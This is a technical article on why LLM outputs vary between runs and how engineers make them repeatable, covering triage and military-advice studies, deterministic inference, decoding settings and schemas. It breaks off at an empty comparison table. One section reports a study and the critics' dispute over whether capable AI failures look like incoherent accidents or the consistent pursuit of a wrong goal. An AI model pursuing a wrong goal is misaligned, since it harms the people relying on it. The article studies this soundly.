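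This doesn't mean a developer should cut reasoning short. A long run may be a sign of uncertainty, in which case shortening it would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the share from variation fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An operator who has confirmed the pattern on their own cases could therefore treat an unusually long run as a reason to check the answer.

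### The mixed effect of size

Larger models made fewer errors, but the share of those errors that came from variation did not consistently rise or fall with size. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the share fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when both variance and systematic error shrink. If a larger model cuts systematic error from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, its total error falls from 12 to 2, but the share from variance doubles from 25% to 50%. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models made smaller errors of both kinds,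 but systematic error shrank faster.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people judged the intelligence of various animals, machines and organisations, and another group judged their coherence. Those judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it has little bearing on how much an LLM's answers vary.

The researchers infer from these results that the failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The distinction does not make a meltdown less harmful to people nearby, but it matters to engineers. Repeating a test on the same case can reveal an intermittent fault that the first run missed, whereas a consistent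 fault would be missed again.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

The researchers originally called the share of error from variance "incoherence", and critics objected that the word implied far more than the researchers had measured. In ordinary speech, an incoherent reasoner is confused or works against itself. But under the researchers' definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a systematic deviation of 0.000001. This model would almost never err, but nearly all of its error would count as incoherence.

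Another objection concerned strategies that are random on purpose. When two doors matter equally, a guard can do no better than toss a coin to choose which one to watch, but a measure that compares the guard's choices from night to night would show high variance. Whether that variance counts as error depends on the target. The guard often misses the target if it is "watch the left door", but meets it if it is "catch half the intruders".

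Some critics thought the main finding trivial. They argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind, while nothing suggests that consistent pursuit of wrong goals should increase at the same rate, so the share of errors from variation is bound to rise. This argument has some force against the comparison between questions, but less against the comparison within a question, where difficulty is the same for both halves. The critics also assume that ordinary mistakes vary between runs, and many don't. For example, a model that has learned a wrong fact will repeat it however hard the question is.

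Critics also complained that the paper's summary emphasised the cases in which larger models scored as more incoherent, when in many of the experiments with language models they scored as more coherent. They doubted that errors small models make because they lack ability could reveal anything about the goals of a far more capable model.

The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for very capable AI. They now use the term "error-incoherence" and, in the summary, describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. But they stood by the finding about length, which they consider their most robust. They also accepted that the broken model would count as coherent, but said the measure is meant to describe what errors look like, not how many there are. They would still prefer the model with tiny errors to one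 whose errors all pointed the same way, because bad behaviour that differs from run to run is less likely to add up to a consistent plan.

Most of this argument doesn't matter to someone approving a medical or industrial system. They can use the share of error that comes from variance to judge whether repeated runs are likely to expose a system's errors, provided the total error is reported with it. If the share fell because systematic error grew while variance stayed the same, the system got worse.

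One commentator suggested that on a long task, an instruction near the beginning may lose its influence by the time the model acts. Engineers could test this by repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should prevent the error if the explanation is right. If the model instead never looked for the relevant information, prompting it to ask should help. Errors that persist after both changes would need another explanation, such as a mistaken priority. Suppose an agent reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin, works through 40 pages of notes and then prescribes penicillin. A tester could run the case many times with and without the allergy repeated on the last page, and compare the failure rates.

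### Advice to doctors and commanders

The best-known medical experiments that asked a model the same question repeatedly used models that are now obsolete, so their percentages don't describe current systems. They remain useful because they tested whether the recommendation changed, which comparing the wording of answers can't show.

Franc, Cheng and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Canadian Journal of Emergency Medicine*, tested ChatGPT on emergency triage. They combined each of 61 written patient descriptions with six prompts, ran every combination 30 times, and asked for a level on the five-point scale that Canadian hospitals use to decide how soon a patient needs a doctor. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 21% of the variation in the levels, and changing the prompt for 4%. This variation changed the recommended action, since each level means a different wait. ChatGPT's accuracy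 was also poor. It chose the right level 47.5% of the time and rated 13.7% of cases as less urgent than they were.

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) had GPT-4 assess simulated patients five times each. In the most detailed set of cases, with 44 variables per patient, a majority of the five runs agreed on a category of diagnosis only 56% of the time. These differences are substantive, though their effect on treatment would depend on how a doctor used the answer.

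Military advice is harder to compare, since a commander may receive a page of free text. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) put five LLMs in the role of adviser during an imagined crisis and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. They first checked that harmless paraphrases had little effect on the measure. Each of the five models gave replies that differed in meaning, and when the researchers read them, they found recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common.

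They also tested the models at temperature zero with prompts that meant the same but used different words. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than sampling did, so switching off sampling alone would have left the larger source of inconsistency in place for those models. In the triage experiment, repetition mattered more than the prompt, so neither result is a safe guide to a different model or task. Inconsistent advice is not always wrong, since two competent officers might disagree about whether to move a ship, and the military experiment did not establish which replies were sound. It did show that a commander who asked only once would not have learned what else the model might have recommended.

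### Half the time and four times in five

Estimates of how long a task AI can handle also indicate the gap between being able to do something and doing it reliably. METR, which measures AI models' abilities, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In May 2026, it estimated that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was 16 hours or more. For an 80% success rate, the length was about three hours.

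This gap does not measure variation between runs. A model with an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks might fail the same tasks every time, like the imaginary system A, or be capable of failing any of them, like system B. METR's figure would be the same in both cases. The real explanation is probably somewhere between the two, and finding out where requires the results of repeated runs on each task.

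Neither level is close to what most safety-critical uses need. METR's method assumes that success falls along a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. If the same curve held for very short tasks, a drop from 16 hours to three would put the task length for 99% success at about four minutes. A few badly designed short tasks could distort this estimate, which is an extrapolation. Even so, a claim that a model can do two days' work is incomplete unless it includes how often the model succeeds and whether it fails on the same tasks each time.

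## Making the computation repeatable

Engineers who control the computers that run an LLM can make it return exactly the same text whenever it receives the same input. They need arithmetic that always runs in the same order, an unchanged model and software, and a record of everything the model received. Switching off sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient. The main drawback is that the model runs more slowly. Customers of commercial models can meet only some of these requirements, because the provider controls the arithmetic.

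### How greedy decoding produces two answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, the 0.1 disappears because there is no room for the 22 digits of the exact answer. So (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives this example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). In another example from the article, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close together.

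The order changes because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for LLMs, the common explanation that the totals depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets the same result every time, down to the last bit.

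*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a processor that has two cores and has to compute a + b + c + d for each request. When four requests arrive together, each core takes two of them and adds the numbers from left to right. To keep both cores busy when only one request arrives, one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and a final step adds the two results. The rounding can differ between the two methods, so a pharmacist who asks a question at a quiet moment and again at a busy one may get slightly different scores for the same tokens.

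Under greedy decoding, such a difference can change the output only when two tokens are almost tied, like "eggs" and "butter" in the recipe. Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first split was harmless. The lab counted different texts but did not check how often the facts changed.

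How likely a reply is to change depends on how common near ties are. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million steps. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, which means that the leading token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. For small gaps, the chance of a swap at any one step is roughly

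½ × (share of steps per unit of gap) × (change in the gap)

The share was around 0.1, and moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063, so the chance is about 0.003 per token. Over a 300-token reply, the chance rises to about 61%. This estimate is rough, but Cooper and colleagues' predictions using this method were typically within a factor of two of their measurements.

Because changes in batch size cause the variation, an operator can get repeatable replies from one machine by processing requests one at a time, provided the software also splits long prompts the same way each time. This wastes most of a GPU's capacity. A commercial service couldn't afford that, but a hospital whose own server receives a few questions an hour might hardly notice.

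### Adding in the same order every time

A busier operator can use software that adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab calls this batch invariance. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model. Producing 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

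The two best-known open programs for running LLMs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method as an optional deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the SGLang version. The method is still slow. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode reduced the tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%, so an operator could need almost four times as many machines for the same traffic. With 32 requests in progress, each step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. At that rate, a 200-token reply takes about 18 seconds instead of four, which is acceptable for a pharmacist but too slow for someone operating a crane.

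These modes also slow down requests that don't need them. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once on SGLang. The server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but this fell to about 415 when one request required deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations.

LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, in which the order of addition never changes. If a token differs from the recomputed one, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last token that matched. Users see only tokens that have passed the check. More than half the requests never needed a correction, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check. A hospital could therefore run its drug advice in deterministic mode and its newsletter drafts in normal mode on the same server.

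CoRun keeps the batch size constant, because most of the standard calculations then give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. It processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In tests on three large models, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. But the dummy tokens waste computation on a quiet server. With only one request in progress, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 places, so a small hospital would need a much smaller batch.

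### Keeping more digits

Another approach makes the rounding errors smaller and leaves the order alone. LLMs usually run on 16-bit numbers, which use little memory but are accurate to only about three digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows one small reasoning model's results on 30 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns give the standard deviation across the 12 configurations.

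| Number format | Bits that store the digits | Accuracy, percentage points | Length of reply, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 7 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 10 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 23 | 0 | 0 |

With 30 problems, each answer moves the accuracy by more than three points, which exaggerates the effect. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one point, even though more than 90% of the replies differed in wording between configurations. In FP32, 2.2% of replies still differed.

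FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores most of the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations. But higher precision can't eliminate the differences. Cooper and colleagues found that each tenfold gain in precision makes swaps about ten times rarer.

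Cooper and colleagues built a system called ReproFuse, which combines 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition to remove the differences between types of GPU. They tested three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, only one problem produced different text, and its final answer was the same on all three GPUs. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. Getting the same output on different GPUs matters to anyone who may have to replay an incident years later, when the original type is no longer available. Nobody has yet shown that ReproFuse works for very large models or across manufacturers.

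It is unclear from the research which batch size is best. Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32, and found that token probabilities varied more in small batches. Fu and colleagues used one GPU and batches of 2 to 16, and found more variation in large batches. The different setups may explain the disagreement. An operator who wants repeatable output should keep the batch size constant rather than look for the size that gives the least variation.

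### Random replies that can be replayed

A system can sample its replies and still reproduce each one. At temperature 1, the pharmacist's LLM has a 0.665 probability of opening its reply with "No", 0.245 with "Only" and 0.090 with "Yes". To sample, the software can lay these probabilities end to end, so that "No" covers the range from 0 to 0.665, "Only" continues to 0.910 and "Yes" takes the rest. It then draws a number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.80, the reply opens with "Only". Anyone who knows the random number generator's seed can repeat every draw.

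The software should choose a new seed for each request and write it in the log. Replies then vary from one request to the next, as the designer intended, but an investigator can regenerate any of them. If the software used the same seed every time, a repeated question would always get the same reply. (Whether a safety-critical system should sample at all, and at what temperature, is a separate choice.)

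Fixing the seed does not make sampling repeatable if the arithmetic varies. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between "No" and "Only" from 0.665 to 0.667. A draw of 0.666 now gives "No" instead of "Only", although greedy decoding would have chosen "No" both times. Rounding can therefore change the sampled token wherever several tokens have a real chance, not only when the top two are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues found that rounding noticeably changed probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and concluded that it probably affects sampled text as well.

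The software must also tie each sequence of random numbers to a request rather than to a place in the batch, as CoRun does. Otherwise, a request that moves to another place when its neighbour finishes would start using the neighbour's numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed, running 32 prompts separately and then together. On each of the three models, every prompt produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities both times. The replies were at most eight tokens long, but they also give a proof that covers longer replies, as long as the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

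### What to fix and what to record

An operator who wants to be able to replay a run needs to do the following:

- Keep a copy of the model, and fix the versions of all the software that runs it, including the GPU's drivers.
- Use the same type and number of GPUs, the same number format, and either a deterministic mode or one request at a time.
- Record the complete text that the model received, including text that software added without showing it to the user.
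- Record the settings and the seed, as well as the tools the model could use and its permissions.
- Record every response from a search, a database or another tool, with the time.
- Record the output and what the system did with it.

Text that the user can't see is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the model produced different text on different GPUs for up to 37.6% of the problems, and the researchers could easily have blamed the hardware. They fixed the date for all the experiments they reported.

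An investigator replaying an agent's run should give the agent the recorded tool responses instead of calling the tools again. A patient's record may have changed since the incident, and a second call could order a second dose. If the agent makes a request that isn't in the log, the replay has departed from the original run and the investigator should stop it.

Old software may have security holes, so keeping the same software versions can conflict with keeping a live system secure. An operator can update the live system and keep the old version on a computer with no network connection, for replays only. Each update needs new tests, because even a change that affects only rounding can change some replies.

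*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* argues that a business process can be traceable without an exact replay. It recommends recording the state before the LLM began, the steps it took, the result of the check on its output and the state that followed. These records are enough to explain why the process accepted a result, but not to find out how often the model would repeat an error.

### What customers of hosted models can get

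A customer who uses a model over the internet can keep most of these records and can ask for a dated version while the provider still runs it. Some providers also accept a seed. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation in 2024 described a seed option and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice changes to the system behind the model. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output. The customer can't choose the batch size, the type of GPU or the number format, and usually can't find out what they were.

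Better contracts may eventually solve this, since the deterministic modes exist and a provider could charge more for one. People use these modes mainly for debugging and verification rather than in live services, and Gond and colleagues suggest that cost may be why. For now, a customer who must be able to reproduce every output exactly should run an open model on their own machines, even though it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

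A customer can also store each reply and return it whenever an identical request arrives. This makes the system repeatable for those requests without the provider's help. However, the system will repeat a wrong reply until someone deletes it, and a correct reply may become dangerous if, for example, the guidance on a drug changes.

### What repeatability is good for

A repeatable system lets investigators replay an incident. It also lets auditors rerun a sample of logged cases and check that the outputs match those in the log. If they don't, the log is incomplete or someone has changed the system.

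Repeatability also helps with regression tests. Suppose a developer rewrites a prompt and two of 100 test answers change. If the system is repeatable, the rewrite must have caused both changes, which could otherwise have happened anyway. But the rewrite may have changed those answers only because the system had scored two options almost equally. So even if both answers went from wrong to right, that is weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

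A repeatable test score can be misleading for a similar reason. The small reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of nine points across configurations. A developer who tested only one fixed configuration would get the same score every time, but that score might be unusually high or low, and it could change on a different GPU. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging many sampled runs when there is enough computing power, and using FP32 when there is time for only one greedy run.

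Repeatability does not make answers correct. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, one model got 93.93% of a set of school mathematics problems right whether it used LayerCast or ReproFuse, and the stricter arithmetic made its wrong answers as repeatable as its right ones.

Repeatable computation also doesn't keep answers stable when the wording changes. The dates in the Llama prompts altered replies even when the arithmetic was fixed, although the date was irrelevant to the problems.

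## Restricting how a model chooses its output

Even when a computation repeats exactly, the designer must still decide how the model chooses its output. Designers can favour likely tokens, discard unlikely ones, allow only certain forms of answer, or train the model to answer equivalent questions the same way. Most of these methods push the output towards whatever the model already gives a high probability. They therefore reduce variability more reliably than they reduce errors, and several can turn an occasional error into a systematic one.

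### Lowering the temperature

A lower temperature gives the most likely tokens a larger share of the probability. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects answers to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature. In the table, an answer counts as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs gave the same letter.

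| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent but wrong | Accuracy over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 82.6% |

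In all three models, at least half of the gain in consistency came from consistently wrong answers. Accuracy rose by two or three points in the small models and hardly at all in the large one. The share of Llama's consistent answers that were correct fell from 86% to 73%, so agreement between runs became a weaker sign of correctness.

Accuracy improved much more in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B base model scored 46% at a temperature of 1.0 and 58% at 0.3. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

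Free-text answers change far more often between runs than single-letter answers do. Nicholson divided the number of different texts by the number of runs and got 0.99 for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature zero, the ratios were 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. They rose to 0.57 and 0.27 when Nicholson also slightly reworded the prompts.

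### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

In an earlier example, greedy decoding recommended the full dose although half the dose was the likelier advice. Because it never goes back on a choice, it can also miss the likeliest reply. Suppose the pharmacist asks about another pair of drugs, and the LLM completes its reply in two steps, with these probabilities:

| First step | Second step | Whole reply |
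|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (0.55) | "at half the dose" (0.40) | 0.22 |
| "Yes" (0.55) | "with weekly blood tests" (0.35) | 0.19 |
| "Yes" (0.55) | "with food" (0.25) | 0.14 |
| "No" (0.45) | "because of the bleeding risk" (0.90) | 0.41 |
| "No" (0.45) | "because of kidney damage" (0.10) | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding picks "Yes" and then "at half the dose", which produces a reply with a probability of 0.22. The reply that warns of bleeding is nearly twice as likely, but greedy decoding can't reach it after choosing "Yes". Beam search can find it, because it keeps several partial replies and compares their total probabilities.

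The most likely single reply may not give the most likely advice. The three replies that begin with "Yes" have a combined probability of 0.55, so approval is more likely than refusal, even though the most likely single reply is a refusal.

The best advice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose wrongly approving a combination does 20 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, and let p be the probability that the combination is safe. The expected harm is 20(1 − p) for approval and p for refusal, so the pharmacist should approve only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search takes harm into account. The model's probabilities also describe how likely text is to come next, which is different from how likely the advice is to be right.

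### Repetition and endless reasoning

In work from 2020 cited by Joshi and colleagues, Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding and beam search often made models repeat themselves. This is probably because once a phrase has appeared twice, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it keeps repeating the phrase. Sampling sometimes picks another token, which breaks the loop.

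Those experiments used much weaker models, but a similar concern applies to current reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. It is unclear how often this happens.

Reasoning models can also get stuck for other reasons. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. The model reasoned until it reached its output limit, and the service then returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the final answer. This is one customer's account of a preview model, and the customer linked the problem to heavy traffic. But software that extracts a dose from the end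 of a reply could pick up a number from unfinished reasoning, so it should reject any reply that reached the output limit.

### Discarding unlikely tokens

Two other settings remove tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. The software then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to one.

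The reply to the pharmacist's first question had a 0.67 probability of opening with "No", 0.24 with "Only" and 0.09 with "Yes". Top-k with k = 2 removes "Yes" and raises "No" to 0.73 and "Only" to 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 has the same effect, because "No" and "Only" already total 0.91. With p = 0.95, all three remain.

Top-p can prevent many of the unlikely choices that sampling would otherwise make in a long reply. In the earlier example of a 200-token reply whose most likely token always has a probability of 0.99, ordinary sampling has an 87% chance of choosing a different token at least once. With p = 0.95, top-p keeps only the most likely token at each step, so the chance is zero. Top-k adapts less well to how certain the model is. With k = 50, it keeps 49 unlikely tokens even when the model is almost certain, but it may discard sensible tokens when there are hundreds of them.

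A team that raises the temperature may bring back replies it thought top-p had excluded, because software commonly applies the temperature first. At T = 2, the three probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so top-p with p = 0.9 keeps "Yes" as well.

According to Joshi and colleagues, Holtzman's group found that top-p matched the variety and quality of human writing better than greedy decoding did. That finding concerns style rather than correctness. Top-p and top-k both remove unlikely tokens, whether they are right or wrong. If "Yes" is the correct opening, sampling without a limit produces it on 9% of runs, while top-k with k = 2 removes it, so every run opens incorrectly.

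### Developers are withdrawing these settings

The leading developers no longer let customers set the temperature in many of their newest models. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google's developer pages. The OpenAI information dates from November 2026, and the information for Gemini 3.6 and 3.5 dates from July.

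| Model | Policy on temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers must remove the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Developers must remove it unless reasoning is off |
| Gemini 3 | Google strongly recommends the default of 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it; later generations will return an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Any value other than the default returns an error |
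| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Setting it can return an error |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud | Must be 1.0 or unset |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepts other values, but the text may then lack Anthropic's watermark |

Top-p mostly follows the same rules, so developers can't use it to get around them. For Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud, it must be 0.99 or unset, so it can remove only the least likely tokens, with a combined probability of at most 1%.

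Anthropic notes that most of its programming libraries still define the temperature field, so code that sets it passes the usual checks and fails only at run time, when the service rejects the request. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter states that OpenRouter's gateway ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own service returns an error.

OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities from its models when reasoning is on. A hospital that uses such a model to recommend doses then can't see whether the recommended dose was only slightly more probable than another, and an accident investigator can't recover that information from the service later.

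### What a rule requiring temperature zero would mean

Suppose a regulator required temperature zero for every LLM that advises on doses. A hospital could not use GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but it could use GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, an older model, or an open model on its own machines. Reasoning usually improves accuracy, though, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning. So the rule could replace a system whose answers vary with one that is more repeatable but makes more mistakes.

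Other suppliers could appear to comply without making the model's output any less random. Their software could send Gemini 3.6 Flash a temperature of zero, which would have no effect, and the log would still show the required setting in every request.

A rule about results would avoid both problems. The regulator could limit how often repeated runs recommend different doses, set a separate limit on dangerous errors, and require the supplier to test the exact model and settings it will use. This rule would apply equally to models without a temperature setting.

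Google suggests other ways to make output more deterministic. Its developer pages recommend putting explicit rules for the task in a system instruction, which is text the model receives with every request. For example, a rule to ask for the patient's weight whenever it is missing removes one reason for replies to differ, although the model may not always follow it. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends changing how much the model reasons or using a structured schema.

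### Schemas and fixed lists

A schema describes the permitted form of an output, such as a drug from the hospital's list followed by a number and a unit. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the schema and rescales the remaining probabilities. A completed output is therefore certain to fit the schema, which lets other programs read it and makes runs easier to compare.

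However, "5 mg" and "50 mg" both fit a dose field. A maximum of 10 mg would exclude the larger dose but still allow 8 mg for a patient who needs 5. A short list of allowed answers doesn't prevent variation either. In experiments by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct had only four letters to choose from, yet it answered just half of the questions consistently at a temperature of 1.0.

A badly designed schema can even make a dangerous answer more likely. Suppose an LLM replies "5 mg" on 50% of runs and "50 mg" on 5%, and asks for the patient's weight on the other 45%. If the schema accepts only a dose, the probabilities of the two doses rise to 91% and 9%. The overdose becomes nearly twice as likely because the schema has removed the safest reply. Designers should therefore include an option such as "cannot answer".

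The software can also distort the answer because it checks only one token at a time. Suppose a schema allows two answers, "No change" and "Halve the dose". The model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Halve" 0.2. After "No", it gives "combination" 0.99, because the natural reply is "No combination of these drugs is safe", and gives "change" only 0.01. The full reply "No change" therefore has a probability of 0.008, far below the 0.2 for "Halve the dose". But the schema permits "No" as a first token and then forces "change", so the system recommends "No change" on 80% of runs, or on every run under greedy decoding. Starting each answer with a token that other likely replies don't share, or having the software compare complete answers, would prevent this error.

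Some models do not let a developer require a structured answer. Developers often do this by forcing the model to call a tool, which means filling in a form for another program. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a request forces a tool call. For Opus 5.5, the company advises letting the model choose whether to call the tool and enforcing the form strictly when it does. The receiving software must then handle replies without a completed form.

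### Reusing approved answers

A hospital can stop using the model to write answers. Instead, pharmacists write and approve a set of answers, and a program matches each new question to one of them or passes it to a person. The wording of each stored answer is the same for every user. Experts can also check every possible answer in advance, which they could never do with an LLM that writes freely.

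The remaining errors come mostly from matching. A question about a child aged three months has nearly the same words as one about a child aged three years, but the correct dose may be very different. Suppose the program uses a loose matching rule, answers 800 of 1,000 questions and matches 2% of them wrongly, giving 16 wrong answers. With a stricter rule, it might answer 500 with an error rate of 0.2%, giving one wrong answer and leaving 500 questions for the pharmacists. The hospital has to measure these rates on its own questions, including pairs that look alike but need different answers.

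Because stored answers go out of date, each one also needs a review date and somebody responsible for withdrawing it.

### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also change the model itself. They collect pairs of questions that mean the same, and add a penalty during training when the model treats them differently:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × D(p, p′)

Here p and p′ are the model's output probabilities for the two wordings, D measures the difference between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, if no tokens other than "No" and "Only" were possible, adding "please" would lower the probability of "No" from 0.55 to 0.475, and training with the penalty would bring those two values closer together.

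The penalty is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, even if both favour the wrong answer. A model that answered every question identically would have no penalty, so the ordinary loss still has to reward correct answers. Developers also need pairs in which one word, such as "elderly", should change the answer. Otherwise, training could teach the model to ignore details that matter.

Consistency training doesn't remove sampling. If "No" has a probability of 0.55 under both wordings, sampled answers will still vary between runs with either wording. Greedy decoding would pick "No" for both, apart from any effect of rounding.

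General progress in AI has not removed the sensitivity to rewording described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved little, while safety and calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate) improved clearly. They take the clear improvements as a sign that developers trained for both. They suggest using such measures as training targets, but warn that a developer could raise a score without fixing the underlying failures. A tester should therefore use new wordings, written by people who have not seen the training pairs.

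### Controllers in robots and vehicles

Engineers often train a controller with random actions, because it can't learn the effect of an action it never tries. After training, they commonly have it take its average action, or its most likely one if it chooses from a list.

Using the average of a model's output distribution instead of a random draw removes unnecessary movements. Suppose a car's controller computes an average steering angle of 2° with a standard deviation of 1°, and chooses an angle ten times a second. Random draws would exceed 4° about 2.3% of the time, or about once every four seconds. Using the average gives 2° every time for the same input.

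The average fails when there are two good actions with a bad one between them. Suppose a controller learns from human drivers, half of whom steer 10° left around an obstacle while the other half steer 10° right. A common training method minimises the average squared error, which for an angle a is

½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100

This is smallest at a = 0, so the controller drives straight into the obstacle. Sampling from the drivers' actual choices would have been safer.

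Taking the most likely action avoids this if the controller can represent the two choices separately. But if "left" has a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49, a slight change in the camera image can make "right" more likely. A controller that makes a new choice ten times a second may then swerve back and forth and still hit the obstacle. The designer can prevent this by making the controller keep its first choice unless the situation changes substantially.

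A fixed action can also trap a robot that can't tell two places apart. For example, a robot with no memory might be looking for a charger in the middle of a corridor, with identical blank walls on either side of the charger. If it always goes right when it sees blank walls, it reaches the charger from the left side. From the right side, it goes to the end of the corridor, comes back to the blank walls and goes right again, forever. If it chooses left or right at random each time, it needs two choices on average to find the charger. Giving the robot a memory would solve the problem without randomness.

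Testing the controller with random actions doesn't show how it will behave without them. Engineers need to test the version that will run in service, in situations with several acceptable actions and in places that look alike.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it restricts | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
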